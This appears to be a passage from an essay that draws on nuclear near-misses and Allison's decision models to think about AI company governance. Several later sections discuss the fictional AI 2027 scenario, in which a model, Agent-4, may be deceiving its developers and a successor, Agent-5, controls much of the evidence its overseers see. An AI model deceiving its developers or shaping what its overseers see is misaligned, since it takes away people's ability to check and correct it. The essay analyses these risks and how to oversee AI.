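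Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and specialist in Russia's strategic nuclear forces, took a position in between. He told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Under that rule they could have fired before any explosion, but they would not have fired in 1983, because the radars had nothing to detect. Petrov's call would have been decisive only if the leaders had been willing to launch on satellite data alone, and neither Blair nor the Federation of American Scientists claims that they were.

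So Podvig is probably right about the main point, even if he is wrong about the explosions. Petrov reported on one source of evidence to people who had others, and they would probably have found the mistake without him.

### What Petrov still deserves credit for

Podvig does not think the call was pointless. He told Korducki in an interview for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025) that it took "courage and guts". The system's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed its warnings, and Petrov was contradicting those computers to his superiors. In a post on the incident for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov didn't know either.

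This seems to conflict with Podvig's claim, in the same post, that someone would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. He can hold both views if the uncertainty is about how far the alarm would have gone before somebody caught it. Before then, the leaders might have issued a preliminary command, for which he says the bar was not very high because it was not an order to fire. But the command would have removed a physical barrier to launch and given a reserve command post authority to fire under certain conditions, at a time of great tension. A second error would then have been more dangerous than the first. Petrov's report made all this less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

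Petrov's decision also made sense if the alarm was as likely to be real as false. Wrongly reporting an attack could have pushed Soviet leaders towards war, while wrongly reporting a false alarm would have deprived them of some minutes of warning. Soviet forces could retaliate after absorbing a strike, so those minutes mattered less than most retellings imply.

Petrov's claim that another officer would have raised the alarm is harder to accept. He told the BBC that the others on his team were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education. But professional soldiers also ran the command centres of the missile forces. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty of these centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake.

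The army gave its officers little reason to follow Petrov's example. It reprimanded him over mistakes in his logbook, and he believed investigators wanted to blame him for faults in the system. He said in 2004 that if he had received an award, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the failure.

### Arkhipov and the torpedo

The case that one person mattered is stronger for Vasili Arkhipov than for Petrov, because no higher level of command stood between the officers aboard his submarine and its torpedo. The submarine, B-59, was one of four diesel submarines that the Soviet Union sent towards Cuba in October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. Valentin Savitsky was its captain, and Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarines' brigade, was also aboard.

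American ship logs record that on 27 October destroyers trapped the submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades as a signal to surface, which it did that evening. The Americans had told Moscow about these signals, but the crew seem not to have received the message.

Our knowledge of what happened inside the submarine comes from witnesses who spoke decades later. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, remembered terrible heat, foul air and explosions that felt like being inside a metal barrel while someone hit it with a hammer. By his account, Savitsky could not reach Moscow, decided war might have begun, and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and chose to surface.

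Arkhipov put the danger at a different moment. In a 1997 talk, the year before he died, he said that after B-59 surfaced, American aircraft flew very low over it, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past the hull. He said the captain could easily have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them. Both accounts could be true, since there may have been two dangerous moments that day. But Savitsky left no known account, and nobody can check exactly what Arkhipov said to him.

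In the popular version, Savitsky needed the consent of both Maslennikov and Arkhipov, and Arkhipov alone refused. Orlov describes only a consultation. Officers from the four submarines also remembered their instructions differently. Some thought that only Moscow could authorise use of the torpedo, while others recalled an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if the Americans holed their hull. Podvig's account of Soviet practice makes a veto even less likely. Crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes once they were on board, and Soviet nuclear weapons did not yet have blocking devices, so even if a rule did require Arkhipov's consent, there was probably no lock to enforce it.

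Arkhipov therefore seems to have been an adviser Savitsky listened to. His advice could still have made more difference than Petrov's, because if Savitsky had ignored it, no one else would have learned of the mistake before the Americans did.

### A veto and a judgement passed upward

People who say that one person can stop a catastrophe often confuse two kinds of power. Someone with a veto can prevent an action by withholding consent, whatever anyone else thinks. Someone who supplies a judgement can only give others a reason to act or not, which they may ignore. The difference shows when the person says nothing: an action can't go ahead without the veto holder's consent, whereas the alarm would have gone up the chain without Petrov's objection.

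Petrov gave a judgement, and Arkhipov probably did too, so neither case is much evidence about how people use a veto. They are better evidence that a dissenting judgement can help when it reaches the decision-maker before they do something irreversible.

Suppose a safety lead at an AI company sees signs that a model may be deceiving its developers, but the signs could be a false alarm. If the company cannot release the model without her signature, the people who want to release it have to satisfy her, and she does not need to prove that it is misaligned. This arrangement is weak because it relies on one person's nerve and competence. Executives under pressure from a rival could also push her to sign or replace her, more easily if her earlier warnings had proved false.

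The power to refuse a release would also not stop a model that the company was already using, as OpenBrain was using Agent-4. She would need the power to switch it off or isolate it, which a company might be more reluctant to grant because each mistaken use would interrupt work.

An engineer who can only report upward is in a weaker position than Petrov was. He recommended doing nothing, which was what would happen anyway unless several other people acted. An engineer worried about a model in use has to persuade someone to act, because otherwise the model stays in use. If her report sits unread for a week, nothing changes that week.

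She also should not report the way Petrov did. He told his superiors firmly that the alarm was false and kept his 50–50 doubts to himself. This did no harm in 1983, when the radars would soon have shown whether he was wrong. An AI company might have no such check. If an engineer thought there was an even chance that a model was deceiving its developers but told her managers it was a false alarm, they would have no reason to investigate. She should use a channel the model cannot alter to tell them the odds and which evidence comes from independent sources.

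Her managers could not follow the Soviet rule of waiting for proof either. Soviet leaders could wait because they expected to have enough missiles left after the first explosions to retaliate. A company that waited for its model to cause a catastrophe might be unable to respond.

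## Allison's models and the view that organisations decide

A safety lead who has suspicions about a model can do little unless her company has already given her the power to isolate it or a channel for reporting it. Graham Allison thought that presidents similarly depend on earlier arrangements. By the time a choice reaches a country's leaders, large organisations have usually gathered the evidence, drafted the options and prepared the forces to carry them out, and officials have bargained over much of the rest.

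The missile crisis gives this view a good deal of support. Kennedy could debate whether to invade Cuba, but he could not invade until the troops were in place, and Glaeser argues that the time they needed effectively set the deadline for a peaceful settlement. The U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace was on a routine air-sampling flight unrelated to Cuba. Kennedy reportedly reacted by saying, "There is always some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word" (Bendor and Hammond, 1992, *Rethinking Allison's Models*).

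Glaeser adds that both leaders lost some control of their forces as units left their peacetime routines and deployed, while each assumed that the other still had full control. ExComm made this mistake about the U-2 shot down over Cuba.

### One blockade, three explanations

Allison set out his argument in the article *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and expanded it in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), which he revised with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999. The book became a standard text well beyond the study of foreign policy. Bendor and Hammond found that scholars cited the book or the article 84 times in 58 journals in 1990 alone.

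Allison asks the reader to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows the pieces but not who moves them. Most people would assume a single player was trying to win. After several games, a careful observer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. The moves might also come from several players who share control of the pieces and bargain over each turn. They might then move a rook in a way that loses their side a knight, because the move makes the rook more important.

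Each of these guesses corresponds to one of his models.

| | Model I: rational actor | Model II: organisational process | Model III: governmental politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A choice by the nation, treated as one person | An output of large organisations | A result of bargaining among officials |
| Question for the analyst | What aim would make this the best option? | Which organisations were involved, and what were their routines? | Who took part, what did each want, and how much power did each have? |
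| What counts as an explanation | A goal that makes the act reasonable | The routine that produced the act | The bargaining that led to the act, which perhaps nobody intended |
| Example from October 1962 | The blockade as the option that best served American aims | Soviet missile sites built in their usual pattern, in plain view | The blockade as the result of a contest among Kennedy's advisers |

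Hood writes in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* (2020) that Allison and Zelikow argue their analysis also applies below the level of national strategy, to organisations such as armed forces that work in very unpredictable conditions. An AI company in a crisis seems to be such an organisation.

### How the examples have aged

Some of Allison's examples have not held up against later evidence. In his article, he illustrates Model I with a well-known argument by Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush about why Khrushchev sent the missiles. They reasoned that he could have protected Cuba with a few medium-range missiles. Because he sent many more, along with longer-range ones that were more expensive and easier to spot, they concluded that he must have wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. But Morgan now ranks the defence of Cuba beside the nuclear balance as one of the two strongest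 motives. Horelick and Rush assumed that if an act was not the best way to reach a goal, that goal could not have been one of the reasons for it.

The 1999 edition added another strong motive, a possible advantage in a confrontation over Berlin. Morgan reports that this explanation has since almost disappeared, because nobody has made a persuasive case for it and Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. An analyst using Model I can nearly always find some aim that makes an act look sensible, so finding one is weak evidence that it was the real aim.

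The missile sites are the most famous example of Model II. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but its crews then laid out the sites in a pattern that American analysts recognised from the air. This makes little sense as part of one leader's plan, but crews following their usual instructions would do just that. Bendor and Hammond think this is a good example, though they allow that the crews may have had sound engineering reasons for the layout. Soviet participants later recalled that a survey team had assured Khrushchev that Cuba's palm trees would hide the missiles. If they remembered correctly, the planners did think about concealment, and the fault lay partly in a bad report to a leader who wanted to hear that his plan would work.

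Allison also cited the Navy's conduct of the blockade. In his account, Kennedy wanted the line of ships closer to Cuba so that Khrushchev would have longer to think, but the Navy kept to its own plan. However, the ships carrying missiles had already turned back, so the extra time would not have affected them.

The example for Model III has held up worst. If the blockade was a result of bargaining that nobody had intended, Kennedy must have preferred something else. Bendor and Hammond find no evidence in Allison's book that he did, and the book suggests that he and his closest associates favoured the blockade. The tapes show him leaning towards an air strike on the first day, but he seems to have changed his mind rather than given up the strike in bargaining. The September decision on U-2 routes fits Model III better, since none of the officials who made it wanted the five-week gap in coverage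 that followed.

### The president's power and his responsibility

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, called the whole approach "misleading, dangerous, and compelling" and argued that it hides the power of the president. Allison had adopted the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, meaning that officials take the positions that suit their departments. The generals in ExComm did recommend force, which fits the saying, but their superior, the defence secretary, was much less keen. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had no department to defend, and Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president.

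Krasner adds that the president chooses most of the other players, decides who gets to speak to him, and can dismiss those who disagree. Departments make policy on their own mainly when the president is not paying attention. Krasner also doubts that routines can explain sudden changes of course, such as President Nixon's visit to China in 1972.

Krasner calls the approach dangerous because it gives leaders an excuse. Voters can punish a president for a bad war only if he could have chosen otherwise. Some writers of the time blamed Vietnam on a failure of the government "machine" and said no president had wanted the war. Krasner replies that a machine can't be held to account, and that the values of Kennedy and Johnson explain the war better.

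Krasner is right about the large decisions of October 1962. Kennedy chose the blockade, offered to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and refused to bomb the battery that had shot down Anderson. But Krasner's argument depends on the president's attention, and Kennedy did not know about the air-sampling flight even though he had focused on Cuba for thirteen days. Leaders cannot watch everything, but they are still responsible for choosing what to watch and setting up procedures for the rest. Allison's view therefore shifts some of the blame to earlier decisions but does not remove it.

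### Whether the models are really models

Bendor and Hammond admire Allison's book but think its logic is weak. They sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether they share goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Models II and III overlap on these criteria because either could describe several people with limited rationality, different goals and incomplete information. It's therefore hard to say which model a piece of evidence supports.

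Model I has the opposite fault of being too simple. Allison's rational actor often seems to have only one goal, makes a single decision at a single moment, and is never uncertain. He also chooses as if nobody would respond. Bendor and Hammond illustrate the importance of responses with a simple game about the missiles. The United States wants to inspect Cuba closely only if the missiles are coming, because close inspection takes resources, while the Soviet Union wants to send them only if inspection is casual. Whichever pair of choices they make, one side would do better by switching, so the only stable result is for each to choose partly at random. Two perfectly rational governments would then surprise each other regularly, even if bureaucrats played no part. Readers who conclude from the book that rational explanations fail are therefore relying on a test that Model I was almost bound to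 fail.

The two authors also reject a central claim of Model II, that an organisation with simple rules will behave tomorrow much as it did today. They take a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before:

next value = 3.7 × current value × (1 − current value)

Starting from 0.4, this gives 0.888, then 0.368, then 0.861, then 0.444, and it never settles down. No real department follows this equation, but it illustrates that knowing an organisation has simple rules is not enough to predict what it will do. In a large organisation, several rules may also apply at once, and an outsider can't easily tell which one the staff will follow.

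Bendor and Hammond object to Model III because a president has little reason to bargain with people he can dismiss. He may have to if they have allies in Congress or know things that he doesn't, but Allison says little about either. They also see hardly any deal-making or leaking to the press in ExComm's debates. ExComm's members may have wanted the same things but disagreed about what would work, in which case they were trying to persuade one another. The model also includes so many influences, from personality to past obligations, that almost any outcome would fit it.

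Allison could reply that he presented his three accounts to generate hypotheses, not to test them. This is a fair defence of the 1969 article, but a weaker one of how later writers have used the models. David Welch, another political scientist, reviewed Models II and III in 1992, when much more was known about the crisis. He argued that neither fitted the evidence as well as its popularity implied, and that an official's post was a poor guide to his views.

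### Safeguards that create dangers

Bendor and Hammond think Allison was too hard on organisations. Without routines, the Americans could hardly have photographed the missiles or run a blockade at all. A well-designed organisation can also be more reliable than any of its parts. When the US Navy developed its Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of *n* teams has a probability *p* of succeeding, and their results are independent, then

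P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Three teams that each have an even chance will together succeed seven times in eight.

The formula holds only if the parts do not affect one another. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan studied what happens when they do. Some theorists held that backups, training and a strong commitment to safety could make even a very dangerous organisation reliable. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, thought that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, so Sagan expected its record to support the optimists. He found many more close calls than he had anticipated, and safety measures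 had helped cause some of them.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm ordering fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed that a war had started. Someone at the base then telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake, and an officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop the planes.

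The guard and the pilots followed their procedures. Both the alarm and the ban on practice alerts were sensible precautions. But the alarm sent a false message to Wisconsin, and the ban gave the pilots a reason to believe it. No one in ExComm could have prevented this by arguing more carefully, because nobody there knew that the two precautions could interact.

Sagan's history supports Model II better than the missile sites do, because it concerns dangers that leaders cannot easily see or remove during a crisis, however much power they have. It doesn't show that backups usually do harm.

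### Three readings of the vote on Agent-4

Allison's models give different predictions about the fictional committee in *AI 2027*.

An analyst using Model I would treat the committee as one person trying to keep the American lead without losing control of AI. Suppose that pausing Agent-4 would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 10 per cent, but raise the chance of losing the lead from 10 to 60 per cent. The committee should then pause if it thinks a takeover is more than five times as bad as losing the lead. Since a takeover could kill almost everyone, the analyst would predict a pause. The analyst would predict no pause if the members think that the danger from Agent-4 is tiny, or that DeepCent's AI would be just as likely to escape control.

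A fuller Model I would include DeepCent's response, as Bendor and Hammond recommend. Each country might prefer that both slow down, but still race because it expects the other to. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players can reach a result that both dislike.

Model II points towards continuing to use Agent-4. An analyst applying it would ask which tests, release rules and shutdown procedures OpenBrain already has. The committee has no routines of its own, because the White House only recently created it by expanding an existing contract. OpenBrain knows how to retrain a model and add monitoring, as its chief executive proposes, but it doesn't seem to have rehearsed working without Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention that companies had lie detectors for AI but ignored them because they gave so many false alarms, so dismissing warnings was already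 routine before this one arrived.

A rule about releases might not help, because the committee is voting on a model that OpenBrain uses internally. According to Fortune (2025), a real panel at OpenAI, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has the authority to halt releases, which would raise the same question of whether that authority covers models used internally.

Even in the slowdown ending, the staff do much of what Model II would predict. They do not shut Agent-4 down at once. They restart older models they already have, and they use Agent-4's help to train a safer replacement because people can no longer keep up with the research on their own.

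Someone using Model III would begin with the members. OpenBrain's chief executive enters the meeting in a strong position because the White House considered replacing him but gave up after his employees protested. The officials have just told the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that they have fixed the problem. Stopping Agent-4 could make that claim look premature. But some of the officials fear that OpenBrain has become too powerful, which gives them a reason to slow it down even if Agent-4 is safe.

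The chief executive also frames the choice. Allison noticed that organisations often offer a leader one real option between two extremes, and the compromise on Agent-4 falls between stopping and carrying on unchanged. Model III therefore predicts something close to the chief executive's proposal. The result could change if a worried researcher drafted the options or if two seats went to other people, even without new evidence about Agent-4.

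The vote alone can't show which prediction is right for the right reason, because both Models II and III could produce a majority for continuing. An observer would need to compare committees, or watch one committee as its situation changed:

- If Model I is right, stronger evidence of misalignment or a larger lead over DeepCent should move the committee towards a pause, whoever sits on it.
- If Model II is right, companies that have practised running without their best model should be much more willing and able to stop it than companies that have not, even with the same evidence.
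- If Model III is right, the result should depend on who has a seat and who writes the options.

Bendor and Hammond's distinction between beliefs and goals suggests another test. Members who disagree only about whether Agent-4 is misaligned should move closer to agreement as alignment tests improve. If they disagree because they stand to lose different things, better alignment tests will change few votes.

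The race ending comes close to testing Model I. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The main objections to stopping in October are now weaker, so a single rational actor with the same aims should at least reconsider. OpenBrain's leaders instead ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. This looks more like Model III. On that reading, the rivalry with China was partly an argument for what the company's leaders already wanted.

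A defender of Model I could answer that by November a newer model, Agent-5, controls much of the evidence the committee sees, so the committee's members may be choosing sensibly based on false information. The story also contains only what its writers found plausible. A real company would leave better evidence, such as drafts showing who wrote the options and records of whether its staff had ever practised switching the model off.

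## Luck and the view that the retellings flatter the deciders

Historians can test Allison's account of the missile crisis because Kennedy taped his meetings. For about 25 years, though, the public relied mostly on what Kennedy, his brother and their aides chose to tell, and they told a story of cool judgement. Some historians and political scientists suspect that many famous escapes were retold in a similar way, with whoever was in charge getting the credit for accidents that nobody controlled and that happened to turn out well.

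### The accidents of October 1962

Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, had urged President Kennedy to bomb the missile sites. In February 1969 he reviewed Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, for *Esquire* and credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck". He thought the blockade had given the Soviets time to finish their missiles and had worked only because Khrushchev became confused and lost his nerve.

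Acheson had a stake in this verdict, since his own advice could still have been right if the blockade succeeded by luck. Given what we now know about the number of Soviet troops and warheads in Cuba, his air strike would probably have needed even more luck. But McNamara, who had favoured the blockade, reached the same conclusion even though it meant giving up some credit. He said that "we lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides". In *Luck in war*, Hatfield contrasts this remark with Donald Rumsfeld's claim that resolve and courage won the Cold War.

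The stray U-2 is probably the best example. The northern lights blinded its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, on his way from Alaska to the North Pole, and he strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and the Alaskan air command sent up fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Dobbs found that Strategic Air Command took an hour and a half to tell McNamara that the plane was in Soviet airspace, and that McNamara and Kennedy learned about the fighters only afterwards. The official history of Maultsby's unit calls his mission "100 percent successful" and doesn't mention the 1,000-mile detour.

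Bernstein lists other accidents of the same kind. American commanders announced DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for war, over open communications. During the crisis the United States test-launched a long-range missile from California. Soviet observers could have taken either as the start of an attack. Neither Kennedy nor his closest advisers controlled these events, and Bernstein found no one in ExComm who dwelt on the chance of catastrophic error. He describes their confidence that they could manage the crisis as "heady and profoundly unrealistic".

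The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has studied this confidence. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) reviews what scholars know about the limits of control in nuclear crises and argues that overconfidence in control is itself dangerous. Leaders who believe they managed the last crisis have less reason to avoid the next. His *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) adds that political and military leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck, but scholars have not accounted for it. Luck here means that something other than the controls working as intended prevented an explosion.

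Judgement can still reduce how much luck a leader needs. Kennedy had commanded a patrol boat in the Second World War, and according to Dobbs he came away believing that "the military always screws up everything". The failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 made him more suspicious of military assurances. He could not stop Maultsby from getting lost, but he had chosen a blockade, so no American bombers were attacking Cuba that day. If they had been, Soviet commanders would have had a better reason to mistake Maultsby's plane for part of a larger attack.

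### How close the near misses came

Lewis, Williams and colleagues, including Pelopidas, extended the luck argument beyond Cuba in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014). Their study for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, covers 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think someone came close to using nuclear weapons. Four date from October and November 1962. Others include an American exercise tape that operators mistook for a real attack in 1979, a faulty computer chip in 1980, and a research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. They conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol.

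Its authors wanted to study human judgement, so they left out accidents with the weapons themselves. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven it. They admit that many more cases may remain unknown, and that other people could interpret these 13 differently.

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, interprets the close calls differently. He reviewed dozens of alleged crises since 1945, along with 12 technical incidents, and rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were prudent and careful. On this reading, a false alarm that somebody catches is evidence that the safeguards work. Petrov's alarm is on the Chatham House list, but Podvig thinks Petrov's superiors would have caught it anyway. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*,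 is similarly sceptical and says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the missile crisis.

Both sides are often describing an officer who distrusts a machine. Lewis and colleagues count his distrust as luck when he breaks the rules to act on it. Tertrais could answer that armed forces choose and train cautious people for these posts, so the officer's caution is a safeguard too. The best way to decide between them is to see how other officers behaved in the same position, and the false order sent to Soviet missile command centres in the mid-1970s comes close to such a test. Only one centre obeyed it, which favours Tertrais, although a system that depends on every officer being careful would still have failed once.

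Tertrais's argument is weaker where no later check existed, as with the torpedo on B-59. It also works better for false alarms than for crises like Cuba, where leaders took risks on purpose. A later Chatham House report (2022) accepted that there is much debate about which cases were close calls.

### Able Archer 83

The sharpest of these disputes concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO command-post exercise held six weeks after Petrov's alarm. In a command-post exercise, headquarters staff practise their orders and communications without deploying troops. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. Lewis and colleagues date the actual exercise to 7–11 November. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening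 than many have claimed* (2017) reprints a letter correcting a scholar who had it starting on 2 November.

Many historians believe that Soviet leaders feared Able Archer was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* sets out the evidence, drawing on a book by Nate Jones, who wrote the letter. NATO's exercises that autumn included a radio-silent airlift of up to 19,000 American troops. During Able Archer, crews loaded realistic dummy nuclear weapons onto planes. The Soviet Union cancelled non-essential military flights and put nuclear-capable aircraft on alert, and the chief of its General Staff went into a command bunker. A Soviet intelligence programme called RYaN was looking for signs of a surprise attack.

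Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) adds that Soviet crews in Eastern Europe loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. American forces would normally have responded with their own preparations. General Billy Minter, the US Air Force commander in Europe, was about to do so when his intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, advised him to hold off. In Slate's telling, Perroots recognised that the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise.

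Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, studied archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and concluded that there had been no near miss. RYaN could not have raised an alarm, because in 1983 it was still a research project, far from operational. Warsaw Pact officials watched the exercise calmly. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had told the head of East Germany's secret police in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. In June 1983 he told a visiting American diplomat that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil, and called this danger their common foe. Miles accepts that some Western officials sincerely believed in a near miss and left many documents saying so, but thinks they were "still entirely wrong".

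The files on RYaN are much stronger evidence for this case than Andropov's remarks, since in the usual story that programme explains how the Kremlin became frightened. Andropov made both remarks before Soviet fighters shot down the Korean airliner and American forces invaded Grenada, and The Conversation quotes him warning that one should expect anything from Reagan.

The Soviet alert is consistent with Miles's conclusion. Armed forces often raise their readiness when a rival holds a large exercise nearby, and loading bombs doesn't show that anyone in Moscow meant to use them. So Miles is probably right that the leadership did not come close to ordering a strike, although records from the Soviet General Staff could still change that conclusion. Minter's restraint was sensible either way, because two forces that match each other's precautions can reach a dangerous state of alert without anyone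 wanting a war.

Miles points out that historians know of so few cases like this that revising one affects their view of the whole. If he is right about this one, Lewis and colleagues lose one of their 13 incidents. If Podvig is also right about Petrov, they lose both of their incidents from 1983, which many people regard as the most dangerous year after 1962.

### Hindsight bias

Deciders also look wiser than they were because readers know how the story ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975).

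Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the background. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, but each group read a different one, so three of them read something false. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the background.

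| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate from the group that read this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Reading that something had happened made it seem about 18 points more likely on average, even when it had not happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. In a third, he asked students to guess what others who didn't know it had said. Both times the estimates were still too high, so the students seem not to have noticed how much reading the outcome had influenced them.

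Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth also tested whether people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated how likely various events there were. When they later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had taken place.

Readers already know that Khrushchev backed down in October 1962, which makes the blockade look safer than it was. Kennedy himself put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even", as Stigler (2016) reports in *The Danger of False Peril*. But Theodore Sorensen, who published this estimate in 1965, wrote that Kennedy gave it after the crisis, when he also knew the outcome.

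The luck view can suffer from the same bias. A historian who knows about the tactical warheads in Cuba may think ExComm should obviously have suspected them. The remedy is to write down an estimate before anyone knows the result. A committee deciding about an AI model could ask its members to do this before they vote.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

People retell the frightening crises, so the famous cases probably exaggerate how dangerous an average crisis is. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides close calls. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about China or North Korea, and warn against concluding that nothing happened there. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that the rule that documents usually become public after 25 years is American, so the count probably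 misses close calls in less open countries. Bennett, in a study of nuclear risk, lists 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation and treats the known cases as a lower bound.

The worst outcomes are missing from the historical record because they would leave nobody to study them. This distortion, called survivorship selection, has led to disagreement about what people can infer from their own survival.

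Suppose that the world has come through ten crises, and that we don't know whether each had a 10 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chances of surviving all ten are:

- at 10 per cent each: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- at 1 per cent each: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Survival was therefore about 2.6 times as likely if the risk was low as if it was high (0.90 ÷ 0.35). Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally probable should now be about 72 per cent confident that the risk was low.

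Some philosophers and risk researchers reject this step. Anyone who asks how the crises went must be alive to ask, so the answer will always be that humanity survived, whatever the risk was. They compare this to fishing with a net that cannot hold small fish. A catch of only large fish doesn't show how many small ones are in the lake. A species that had survived enormous risks would have the same clean record as a careful one, and would be wrong to feel reassured by it.

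Defenders of the ordinary rule reply with a story about a firing squad, popularized by the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner faces many expert marksmen, and all of them miss. Although he could not have observed his own death, he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. He can compare how likely he was to survive on each explanation, and we can do the same for the ten crises. If a hundred worlds faced the higher risk and a hundred the lower, about 35 of the first group and 90 of the second would still have people in them, so most survivors would live in the safer kind. The other side can answer that we have no reason to think of ourselves as a random draw from many worlds, since there may only ever have been one.

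The defenders seem to have the better argument, at least for the Cold War. Many people alive before the missile crisis could have written down how likely they thought they were to survive it, and it would be strange if they then had to ignore the result. But odds of 2.6 to 1 are not very reassuring, and someone who already had strong reasons to believe in the higher risk should still believe in it.

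The puzzle applies fully only to disasters that kill everyone. If somebody had fired a single nuclear weapon in one of the 13 Chatham House incidents, plenty of witnesses would have survived, so the fact that nobody did is evidence about how great the danger was. If each incident had carried an independent 50 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all 13 without it would have been about one in 8,000, so they can't all have been that close. But at 10 per cent each, the chance would have been about one in four, and at 5 per cent slightly better than even. The record therefore rules out the most alarming stories, but it doesn't show that the danger was small.

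Clean records are even less informative about rarer events. In 1955 a US Army office proposed an acceptable risk of an atomic bomb going off by accident in the United States. Lewis and colleagues give the figure as 1 in 125, presumably per year. At that rate, the country would still have a two-in-three chance of going fifty years without such an accident. Ten releases without a catastrophe would likewise be weak evidence that an AI company's next model was safe, especially if that model was more capable than the others.

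### *Thirteen Days* and the missile trade

Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* was published in 1969, the year after his assassination. For a long time it was the closest readers had to a record of ExComm's debates, but it differs from the tapes in several important ways.

In the book, Robert Kennedy opposes a surprise attack on moral grounds. He did make that argument during the crisis, but not at the start. Dobbs found that on the first day he was a leading advocate of invading Cuba. He wondered aloud about staging a pretext like the sinking of the *Maine*, the American warship whose loss in 1898 helped start a war with Spain. After that he moved between camps depending on the signals from his brother.

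He also takes credit for the idea of answering Khrushchev's first offer and ignoring the second. Admirers later named this the "Trollope ploy", after a Trollope heroine who treats a squeeze of the hand as a proposal of marriage. Dobbs thinks his account is partly true, since Robert Kennedy and Sorensen did redraft the reply to emphasise the first offer. But several other people also worked on the reply, and the president secretly accepted the main demand of the second offer.

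The book's account of that demand is its most serious distortion. Robert Kennedy describes telling Dobrynin that there could be no deal over the Jupiters under threat, but that the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis. Sorensen, who edited the manuscript, admitted at a conference in Moscow in 1989 that Kennedy's diaries had described the trade explicitly. He had cut that description because the trade was still secret. Bundy had revealed the promise to remove the missiles a year earlier in his book *Danger and Survival*.

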